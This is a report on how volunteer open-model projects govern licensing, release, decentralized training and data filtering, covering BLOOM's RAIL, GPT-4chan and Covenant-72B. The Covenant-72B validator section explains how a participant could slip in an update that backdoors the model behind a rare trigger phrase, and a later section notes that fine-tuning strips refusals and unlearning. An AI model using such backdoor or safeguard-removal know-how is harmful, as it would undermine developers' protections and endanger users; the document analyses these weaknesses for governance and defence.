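BigScience first considered banning commercial use. According to Jernite and colleagues, participants found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other features of a use. The project instead chose a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which allows commercial use but forbids particular applications. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had proposed such licences as a way for developers to set and enforce norms alongside legislation.

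The licence that BigScience (2022) wrote for BLOOM, dated 19 May, has four main parts:

- Everyone who contributed to the model gives users permission to copy, modify and share it for free.
- Users agree not to use the model in 13 listed ways.
- Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must put the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement and supply a copy of the licence. This includes companies that keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it.
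- The licensor may restrict uses that break the licence, "remotely or otherwise".

The duty to pass on the restrictions even covers a new model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM.

A licensor's power to restrict use is much weaker than it sounds. BigCode kept the clause granting this power in its version of the licence, but acknowledges in its guide that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting use. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the licensor can only complain to the user, ask a website to remove the model, or sue.

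BigScience also made the copyright permission irrevocable, and no clause ends it when someone misuses the model. The licence does, however, end a user's patent rights if the user sues over patents. BigScience could still argue that the copyright permission was "subject to" the restrictions and so never covered forbidden uses.

### What the 13 restrictions forbid

The restrictions fall into five groups:

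- Illegal acts: breaking any applicable law, and exploiting or harming children.
- Deception: spreading false information in order to harm others, impersonating people, and publishing machine-generated text without saying so.
- Attacks on individuals: harassment or defamation, and spreading personal information that could hurt someone.
- Discrimination and manipulation: harming people because of their behaviour or personality, discriminating on legally protected grounds, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group.
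- High-stakes decisions: fully automated decisions that affect legal rights, medical advice, and information for use in courts, policing, immigration or asylum.

The project's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, traces the list of forbidden uses to the ethical charter and to upcoming laws such as the EU's AI Act. Jernite and colleagues mention Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III of the Act, then a draft. They also drew on the model card and participants' opinions.

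BigScience copied much of the wording of one restriction from Article 5 of the draft Act, which proposed to ban AI that exploits a group's vulnerabilities to distort someone's behaviour harmfully. The licence's restriction on judging people by their behaviour or personality resembles the same article's ban on social scoring. The draft applied that ban only to public authorities, but the licence's restriction covers everyone.

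Annex III listed policing, migration, asylum and justice among its high-risk areas, where the Act would allow AI under strict conditions. BigScience banned the use of BLOOM in these areas altogether. It had no inspectors to check whether a police force was meeting conditions, so a ban was easier to write and understand.

The licence's restrictions are less closely connected to the charter. The discrimination clauses fit the charter's value of inclusivity, but its value of "responsibility" could justify almost any restriction on the list. The ban on medical advice probably has more to do with BLOOM's technical limits than with the charter.

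### How the terms changed

People kept asking whether BLOOM was really open, partly because some similar licences allowed only research. The volunteer group behind RAILs therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licences that allow any use outside the forbidden list, adding an "M" when the licence covers a model. In August, BigScience (2022) published a general OpenRAIL-M licence that any developer could use. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes it as almost the same as BLOOM's licence.

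BigCode made larger changes for StarCoder in 2023:

| Subject | BLOOM licence, May 2022 | OpenRAIL-M, August 2022 | BigCode's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled machine-generated content | Forbidden in any context | Forbidden in any context; now includes images and code | Forbidden in public contexts |
| Impersonation | Forbidden | Forbidden without the person's consent | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
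| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for a professional |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Supplying information forbidden | Supplying information forbidden | Fully automated decisions forbidden |
| Malware | Not listed | Not listed | Forbidden |

BigCode also dropped the word "irrevocable" and made the permission conditional on obeying the restrictions. The condition could matter in an American court, where breaking a condition of a copyright licence can be copyright infringement, while breaking an ordinary promise is only a breach of contract. Users must click to accept the terms, which makes it harder for them to claim they never agreed. Companies may reword the restrictions as long as the new wording serves the same purpose.

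One of the changes weakened the licence. BigScience had forbidden uses that have the effect of discriminating, but BigCode forbids only uses intended to discriminate. A recruitment tool that rejects older applicants because of a flaw nobody noticed would break BigScience's discrimination clauses but not BigCode's, although it might still break BigCode's general ban on illegal uses.

### A breach two versions away from BLOOM

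In a hypothetical case, a travel agency in Porto fine-tunes BLOOM to answer customers' questions and publishes the new model with BLOOM's use restrictions attached. A student in Toronto shrinks the agency's model to run on a laptop and uploads it under the MIT licence, without the restrictions. A man in Leeds downloads the student's model and uses it to write abusive posts about a local councillor from fifty fake accounts.

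| Event | Who would notice? | Who could sue, and under what right? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes its version | Anyone who reads its model page | Nobody, because the agency kept to the terms |
| The student drops the restrictions | Anyone who compares the licences | BigScience's contributors or the agency, under copyright if they hold any, or possibly under contract |
| The man harasses the councillor | The councillor and the social media company, though probably not which model he used | The councillor, under harassment or defamation law; perhaps the copyright holders |

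The student's breach is the easiest to detect. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes software that traces chains of modified models and flags any model without a RAIL that comes after one with a RAIL. The paper treats these cases as possible violations that someone still needs to check.

The man in Leeds never saw the restrictions, so it would be hard to show that he had agreed to them. A copyright claim would not depend on his agreement, because the student could not give away rights that belonged to other people. But whoever brought the claim would have to prove that they owned the copyright, and BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than a thousand people that was never a legal entity. They would also have to find the man and pay a lawyer.

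The licence requires its restrictions to be "enforceable" but does not specify by whom, as the lawyer Mitchell (2023) points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. It is unclear whether the agency has to act against the student, whether BigScience could sue the agency for doing nothing, or whether the councillor could rely on the licence at all. Mitchell compares this to a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy argued that people who buy a product can enforce the licence for its software.

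Mitchell argues that a stronger licence could require developers to enforce the restrictions on their own users and report suspected violations, and could let victims sue. These are sensible ideas, but BigCode's version, released a few months later, included none of them.

### How many models have these licences?

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licence labels on Hugging Face in January 2024. Of 174,163 model repositories with a licence, 41,700 (24.0%) had a RAIL, up from 1% in September 2022. Only Apache licences were more common, at 38.1%.

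The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, and sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Several of the researchers had worked on RAILs and wanted the licences to succeed, but anyone can check the counts against public data.

Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL, and people who published modified versions had to keep the licence's restrictions, so the rapid growth does not mean that tens of thousands of developers each compared licences and chose a RAIL. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL model. RAILs came fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

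By May 2025, the share of licensed models with use restrictions had fallen by half. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found such restrictions in 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The number of restricted models had still almost doubled, to about 78,000.

The result depends on which licences are counted. The 2025 paper treats the terms of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as RAILs, while the 2024 count listed Llama 2 separately. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broad category of licences written for machine learning and arrived at 19.0% in April 2025.

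Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. DeepSeek put restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the restrictions on its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back.

Some later community models have licences that forbid harmful uses, and others don't. BigCode used its own OpenRAIL-M licence for StarCoder2 in 2024. EleutherAI chose Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses, for Pythia and for Comma, a 2025 model trained on openly licensed text.

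### Do people follow the terms?

Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into 136,375 software projects on GitHub. Of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4% had a licence of the same kind. Most had a permissive licence, which suggests that many programmers treat a model like any other free software component.

The figure probably overstates how often people break the rules. The researchers looked for code that runs a named model, but such code often just downloads the model from Hugging Face. A programmer who publishes such code may not have distributed the model, and so may have no duty to pass on the restrictions. A company could also put the restrictions in its terms of service, which the researchers did not examine. Still, many people who use these applications probably never learn what they are forbidden to do.

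Developers neglect simpler licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organisations had released under permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and the copyright notice that such licences require, and none of those seven were among the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta.

Neither audit measures misuse, such as harassment. Whether a programmer keeps or drops the restrictions doesn't show whether they harm anyone. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for checking whether users obey the restrictions were "severely lacking". They suggested a public place to report violations and methods for tracing a model or its output to the source.

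### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms. Developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts on online services. There appears to have been no lawsuit over a RAIL's restrictions between then and December 2026.

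Developers have had obvious opportunities to enforce their licences. People have used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, although the terms of models such as Stable Diffusion forbid harassment. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that produced such images. The city sued under a California law against unfair business practices, so it did not need to rely on a model's licence or get help from the developer.

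Henderson and Lemley think developers have good reason to avoid court, because copyright probably does not cover model weights. Copyright does not protect purely functional things, and weights arguably fall into that category. *Shadow Derivatives*, a law review essay, likewise argues that weights are neither expressive works nor distinct inventions. If nobody owns a copyright in BLOOM, people don't need BigScience's permission to copy it, and BigScience can't sue them for infringement when they ignore the licence's conditions.

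A contract might still work against someone who clicked to accept it, although some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Contracts generally bind only the people who made them, so BigCode's click-through agreement improves its legal position against people who accept it when they download the model, but not against people who get a copy elsewhere.

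This analysis covers American law, and a court elsewhere could decide differently. A volunteer project would still be unwise to count on winning a lawsuit to enforce its licence. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them, but they accept that without enforceable licences, developers have even fewer ways to prevent misuse.

### Are the restrictions too vague?

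The most disputed restriction requires people to disclose machine-generated text. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the researcher murawaki objected that the requirement threatened work on linguistic steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. People could use the technique to get around censorship, but labelling the text as machine-generated would defeat the purpose. BigScience promised to discuss the problem.

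BigCode's narrower wording does not solve this problem, since someone evading censors may well hide a message in a public post. The wording is also awkward for programmers. BigCode's guide gives the example of a company that sells a coding assistant and must tell customers that the code is machine-generated. Read literally, the clause also requires a programmer who publishes even a few lines written by StarCoder to label them, which many would not expect.

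Lawyers disagree about how much vagueness matters in court. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) disputes fellow lawyer Kate Downing's argument that vague rules may have no legal force. Outside court, vague wording can deter careful users without stopping fraudsters, who don't read the licence. A hospital researcher, for example, may avoid a useful experiment because it looks like medical advice.

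The RAIL Initiative answers that people with a harmless use can ask the licensor for an exception. That works if the licensor is a company with a legal department, but a volunteer project may wind down soon after it issues the licence. BigScience, for example, held its last workshop eight days after the date on BLOOM's licence.

Differences between licences also make it harder to combine material. McDuff and colleagues note that a developer who builds on GPL software may be unable to use an OpenRAIL, because the GPL does not allow extra restrictions. Someone who combines material under two RAILs will probably have to obey the stricter terms of both. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses that developers can select with an online tool. Users of their tool generated just over 300 licences in its first 14 months, most often for research-only releases. This shows some demand, but each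 new combination of clauses gives users another licence to read.

### Is a RAIL an open-source licence?

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) is not an open source licence, as BigCode acknowledges. The usual definition of open source lets people use software for any purpose, while a RAIL forbids some uses. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* describes a webinar in which supporters of RAILs discussed other names, such as "responsible source". A different name would avoid confusion, but many critics object to the restrictions themselves.

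In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called RAILs "nonfree and unethical" (Slashdot, *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*). It argued that use restrictions give developers power over users. It also objected that RAILs do not require developers to release the training data or code people need to control their own computing, so a company can look responsible while withholding both.

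The second complaint is fair, but the Apache and MIT licences do not require the release of training data either. The strength of the first complaint depends on how likely developers are to abuse their power. A company could write a list of forbidden uses that mainly protects its own business, as some AI companies do when they forbid customers to train competing models. BigScience's list has no such clause. The foundation would rather fight injustice by supporting free software and strong copyleft licences, but those licences would not stop anyone from using BLOOM to harass people.

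### Which users can a licence influence?

Supporters don't expect a RAIL to stop everyone. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the possibility of enforcement can deter people. It concedes that the restrictions alone may not prevent misuse of an openly released model. Supporters also believe licences spread norms, guide companies, and give hosting websites a reason to remove a model.

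There is some evidence that norms have spread. McDuff and colleagues found similar bans on harassment in BigScience's licence and in the terms for Llama and Gemma. Nearly all seven licences in their earlier study covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts. But AI companies had their own reasons to forbid these things, and some already did so in their terms of service, so BigScience may deserve only part of the credit.

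A RAIL is most likely to influence companies that build products on a model. They have lawyers, customers and a reputation, and a competitor or journalist can find them. Unlike BigScience, a company that runs a StarCoder-based assistant on its own servers can also write the restrictions into its terms of service, watch for abuse and close accounts. Universities and public bodies may be similarly careful, sometimes to the point of giving up harmless research.

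Many hobbyists will copy a model without reading its licence, though some would probably keep the restrictions if the upload page filled them in automatically. An anonymous harasser or a criminal gang has little reason to follow the licence. A government that has decided to use a model for surveillance also has little reason to, unless its own courts or officials take the licence seriously.

The licence also influences the developers who choose it. One of the four developers interviewed by McDuff and colleagues described a tension between wanting to share a model openly and worrying about how people would use it. A RAIL can ease that worry without making the worst misuse much less likely. This does little harm if the developers would have released the model anyway, but it could increase the risk if they would otherwise have withheld the model.

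## How do these projects decide whether to release a model?

EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode each set out to publish a model before they had one to test. Afterwards they mostly debated how to publish it, and in their documents on the subject, they name no test result that would have stopped a release. The best-known refusal of the period was by Hugging Face. In 2022 it blocked a model that produced hateful text, which one man had made from EleutherAI's GPT-J, after people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

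### The choices within a release

Developers can let anyone download a model, or they can gate it so that users must accept terms or wait for approval. They can also publish everything at once or in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, an early attempt at careful sharing (The Gradient, 2022). Publishing a smaller version first gives people time to notice misuse, but this helps only if someone is watching and is prepared to cancel the next stage. BigCode released its small SantaCoder model more than four months before the much larger StarCoder, but Hughes and colleagues describe these simply as two cycles of development.

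Projects also choose between releasing the base model and a tuned one, which may refuse harmful requests. Researchers often want the base model anyway, along with snapshots from training that show how its abilities developed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) announced snapshots taken every 1,000 steps of a 150,000-step run.

A project has to decide which tests to run before release and who can block the release if the results are bad. If nobody has that power, the results can only affect the documentation, not whether the model is released.

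| Model | What the project published | Stated reason | Tests for harm | Who decided | Refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) and GPT-NeoX-20B (2022), EleutherAI | Full weights | Safety researchers need access, and others can build such models anyway | None for bias or toxic text among the tests listed for GPT-NeoX | Black and colleagues name nobody | None described |
| BLOOM (2022), BigScience | Full weights, with use restrictions | People outside the project should be able to examine it | Bias tests planned for several languages | Working groups, by consensus | None described |
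| StarCoder (2023), BigCode | Full weights, after users accept the licence | Secrecy about coding models hinders accountability and shuts out smaller labs | The governance card names malware and insecure code as hazards; it covers process and gives no results | Working groups, with the steering committee as tie-breaker | None described |

The GPT-NeoX paper credits people by name for the code, the experiments and the analysis of wider effects, but credits nobody with the decision to release the model. Several outside researchers, including John Schulman and Evan Hubinger, commented on drafts. Their comments were useful scrutiny, but commenting on a paper does not give someone a veto over the model.

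EleutherAI also released GPT-NeoX without measuring how well it could code, because coding tests were harder and more expensive to run than expected. The team had made many design choices to improve that ability. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, co-founder Connor Leahy hoped that academics would investigate problems such as bias once they had access to the models. Their findings could help users but would come too late to affect the release.

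BigScience planned much more testing. Jernite and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that decisions about release should be based on an extensive understanding of how a model behaves. Participants from across the workshop proposed tests, which were put into a common format at a hackathon. Existing bias tests were of limited use because they focused on English or on other kinds of model. Jernite and colleagues also warned that a bias test can reveal a serious fault but can't show that a model is free of bias. Yet they planned to make the weights widely available as soon as training ended, and they didn't explain what finding would change that plan.

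At BigCode, the two host companies' research agreement covered both training and releasing models. The steering committee had the final say and came closest to being a body that could refuse a release.

Projects have good reason to promise publication early, because volunteers who give months of unpaid work want to know that a sponsor won't keep the result for itself. But the promise also makes a later refusal to publish look like a betrayal, so a project should probably state its exceptions when it recruits people.

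### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI argued for release more fully than the other projects. In its blog post *Why release a large language model*, written while it was still working towards a model like GPT-3, the group argued that some safety research is impossible without the weights of a large model. Researchers who study how a model produces its answers have to look inside it, and some abilities appear only in larger models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted the research done before more dangerous models arrived.

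EleutherAI also thought keeping models like GPT-3 secret was futile. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had shown that the method was simple and mostly took money, and EleutherAI believed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment that paper appeared. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the harm from such technology, and saw no way to keep models from anyone with enough funding. In response to concerns about machine-written propaganda, it called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop.

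Black and colleagues wrote that people who opposed release rarely proposed giving up their own use of the models. The researchers also considered companies and governments far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm.

The claim about research has held up best. Black and colleagues listed seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had already made possible. But this supports giving the weights to researchers, which a project could do without releasing them to everyone, by approving applicants one at a time. Someone would have to read the applications, and the process would burden students and independent researchers, the people EleutherAI most wanted to help. Whether the protection justifies these burdens depends largely on how much harm an ordinary person could do with the model.

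The claim that secrecy is futile is weaker, partly because the 99% figures are guesses. EleutherAI also argued that if "random volunteers" could build such a model in their free time, just about anyone could, but capable engineers built GPT-NeoX-20B, using 96 data-centre processors supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave. Most people who might misuse a model have neither the skill nor the machines to build one, so a free download makes a real difference to them.

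Companies now publish much stronger open models, so another model at GPT-NeoX's level would give a malicious person almost nothing new. It would also give safety researchers less than it once did, although volunteer projects still tend to publish training data and snapshots that companies withhold. EleutherAI took reassurance from years of safe experience with GPT-3, but that experience is poor evidence about today's best open models because they are far more capable.

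EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private. It wrote that it would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and far larger than any model EleutherAI actually had to decide whether to release.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its ability. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, while INTELLECT-1, a quarter of the size, scored 32.7%.

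A more useful limit would depend on a model's tested capabilities. Black and colleagues allowed for such a limit when they wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and urged other developers to think carefully about what, how and when they publish.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a model called GPT-4chan. He had made it by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then used it to run bots that posted there as if they were human. The Gradient reports that they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours.

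Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. He had contacted the company a few weeks earlier, and it changed its position several times after the video came out:

1. After a lot of internal debate, Hugging Face left the model up. It required clear warnings and switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser. Its chief executive explained in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that the user KCramer opened on the model's page, that the model could help researchers study hateful text and the flaws in existing tests.
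2. Commenters objected that people had already downloaded it over a thousand times. The company had been working on a gating feature, and rushed it out for this model.
3. Soon afterwards, it disabled downloads altogether.
4. Kilcher opened another discussion, *Conditions for availability*, to ask what terms would get the model restored. Hugging Face staff replied that they had decided to block it "indefinitely", because they could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research.

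Users had meanwhile put copies on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to those copies from the model's page, but allowed him to link to his project website, even if that site explained where to find the model.

Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that people could not have caused with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient compared this to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet reported an attack. Kilcher was right that others could have tuned GPT-J themselves, but he had spent about three months on the project, and everyone who downloaded his model could skip that work.

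Kilcher also defended GPT-4chan as useful to researchers, noting that it beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, however, all of these models did worse than random guessing. The Gradient suggests that GPT-4chan had probably lost some misconceptions and was answering more randomly. The model could still have been useful for work on detecting hate speech, but that did not require a public download. Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for the logs of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the model the same way.

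Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, recommended a version of this in *Decision to Post*. Medical researchers who want sensitive data often have to describe their study and sign an agreement. Requiring the same for the model would not have met Hugging Face's standard, since an approved applicant could still break the agreement. But it would have turned away most people who wanted the model for fun or harassment, and would have been much better than an open download followed by a ban.

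### Who governed GPT-4chan?

Kilcher made nearly all the important decisions. He chose the data, ran the bots and uploaded the model. EleutherAI had released GPT-J, the original model, but could not recall it or prevent him from tuning it. Kilcher said 4chan had blocked him, so the message board had some control over the bots. Percy Liang and Rob Reich later circulated a statement condemning the deployment. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it, but they had no authority over him.

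Hugging Face had the most power over distribution because so many developers get their models there. Its block made GPT-4chan harder to find and showed that the company would not host it, but the block could not affect the copies people already had.

The company could have done far more before the upload. One of its staff wrote in *Conditions for availability* that they should have asked Kilcher to delay. A host can't inspect every model by hand, but it can review the few whose authors warn it in advance and keep those models private until it decides whether to release them.

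A volunteer project that withheld its model today would do less to prevent another GPT-4chan, because people can build on models released by companies. Another user later announced two models in the Hugging Face post *GPT4chan Series Release*. The user built them on models from Meta and Mistral and tuned them on 4chan posts, but left out /pol/, the board used to train GPT-4chan.

### Training a model over the internet

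Hugging Face could at least block the copy it hosted, but withholding a model is harder when people in many places train it together, because they may all have copies before anyone decides whether to release it.

Volunteers have pooled computers for science before. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Training a language model this way is harder because the computers must keep their copies of the model's weights in sync. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek's V3 over ordinary home internet connections would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged full updates after every step.

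Newer methods make the computers exchange much less. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, as the product of the largest collaborative run of this kind. The run repeated five steps:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on an assigned share of the text.
2. The participant's software works out how the weights have changed, keeps only the largest changes and rounds them off. This makes the update more than 146 times smaller. The software saves what it left out and adds it to later rounds.
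3. The participant uploads the update to online storage.
4. A program called the validator scores the updates and selects the ones to use.
5. All participants download the selected updates and apply their average.

The last step uses this formula:

new weights = old weights − α × average of the selected updates

Each update is the old weights minus the participant's newly trained ones, so subtracting the average update moves the shared model towards what the participants learned. The number α, which was 1 for most of the run, controls how far it moves.

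Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, could join. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that financially rewards people for contributing computing power. Most participants were probably closer to paid suppliers than volunteers.

Earlier training runs were less open. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which used up to 14 groups of processors, and Nous Research's Consilience, which was trained on the company's Psyche network, admitted only approved participants. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help post-train an existing model for INTELLECT-2, but returned to a central facility for the larger INTELLECT-3. Pluralis Research came closest to the older idea of volunteer computing when it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network.

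These models are still far from the frontier. Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation to train as INTELLECT-1, using the common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models. The computation used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that the projects could gather enough computers to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so its release probably added little risk. The training method could matter more if others use it for stronger models.

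### Who can stop a run, or withhold its model?

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, kept a good deal of control even though anyone could join. The team chose the training data and split it into shares. It extended the schedule when fewer people took part than planned, lowered α when progress stalled, and did the final tuning itself. It could presumably also end the official run. Nous Research likewise decided what Psyche would do after Consilience, announcing in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several new models.

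People who control the payments may also be able to stop a run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) covers Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves really controlled the network and had suspended token payments to the company's projects. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. If Dare is right, one person could remove most participants' reason to take part.

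Withholding the finished model would be much harder than stopping the run. Every participant in Covenant-72B's training applied the same updates and ended each round with the full model, so any of the 20 or so could have saved a copy and published it, whatever Covenant AI decided. A project that trains this way needs to assess the risks before and during training, because by the end strangers already have the model.

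Pluralis's method could give a project more choice over whether to release its model. It splits the model itself among participants, so each needs to hold only some of the parameters. No participant could then publish a working model without getting the missing parameters from others. This design is the better choice for a project that may want to withhold its model, even if it is harder to run.

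The validator in Covenant-72B checked whether each update improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. If it didn't help more on the assigned text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled updates so that no participant could dominate the average. These checks are good at catching cheats and faulty machines, but they don't measure harmful behaviour. Because the validator tested only small samples of text, a malicious participant might have passed with an update that improved ordinary predictions but also trained the model to behave harmfully in response to a rare phrase.

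In future runs, the organisers could test the shared model for dangerous abilities at regular intervals and program the validator to reject all further updates if the model failed. Participants who disagreed could still continue training their own copies, but they would have to find their own data, validator and money.

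## Can a project remove dangerous knowledge before release?

A project can keep much specialised knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text before training. This makes the knowledge harder to add later, but not impossible. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the University of Oxford published the fullest public test of the method in August 2025. Their filtered models knew less about hazardous biology and were about as capable in other ways, but they could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

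### Why refusals don't survive release

Screening and account checks stop working once people run a model on their own machines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, but mostly affects how it responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so further training can bring that knowledge back out.

Unlearning methods try to disrupt a model's knowledge of a topic after training, but they have held up poorly. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attacked the best of these methods, the protection lasted several hundred training steps at most. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model reads a batch of text.) Training on harmless text can also undo the protection, so an organisation that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally remove it.

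EleutherAI had long argued that safety researchers need access to model weights, so it had reason to look for a safeguard that could still work after the weights were released.

### How the filter chose what to remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, started with 409,935,485 documents from an English-language web collection. Their full filter had three stages:

1. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had linked to hazardous biology. It then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk. After further pruning, the list had 6,178 terms.
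2. Software searched every document for these terms and accepted any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reviewed the rest and decided which to remove.

The "strong" filter skipped the third stage and removed everything the search had flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier only for the last part of training, when the data contained a higher share of scientific papers. Both filters removed 8.42% of the documents, about 35 million, from the main part of training. The weak filter added 0.61% to the computing needed for training, and a version that used the classifier throughout added 0.83%.

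The team released 18 models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some of which shared a training run. One finished model had no filtering, and five had different filter settings. Four more were snapshots from partway through training, and six combined filtered or unfiltered training with unlearning. The team trained the last two on deliberately false biology, hoping to confuse them further. This didn't help, and it often raised their scores on real biology.

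The unfiltered model had the same design as the others and was trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison is good evidence that filtering caused the differences in the models' knowledge.

### What the proxy test measured

A public test that asked for weapon instructions would have to include the answers, so the researchers used a proxy test of related knowledge that is safer to publish. The test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, genetic techniques and the history of bioterrorism. A low score suggests that a model lacks some of the groundwork for helping someone make a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it could help, because that would take many other abilities.

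A model can also easily raise its score on the test without knowing the answers. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions and kept the remaining 868. They also ran a version that did not show the model the options, in which they measured the probability it assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

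| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main training | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last part | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

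The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but clearly better than guessing on multiple choice. The weak filter halved the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, from 18 points to nine. A companion article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, describes the best results as close to random chance, which is fair only for the version with hidden options.

General ability barely changed. The higher average score with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

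There are two reasons for caution about the biology scores. The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with compared with Meta's slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The labelled papers behind the filter also included some that the question writers had used, so the scores are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

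### How long the ignorance lasts

To see whether the knowledge would return, the researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the labelled papers. The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model that was protected only by unlearning recovered after a small fraction of that training. Further training on Wikipedia text also undid the unlearning but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

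In a University of Oxford press release, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since the models learned some of the missing biology and the experiment stopped at 10,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not a large amount, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Casper and colleagues estimate that such retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

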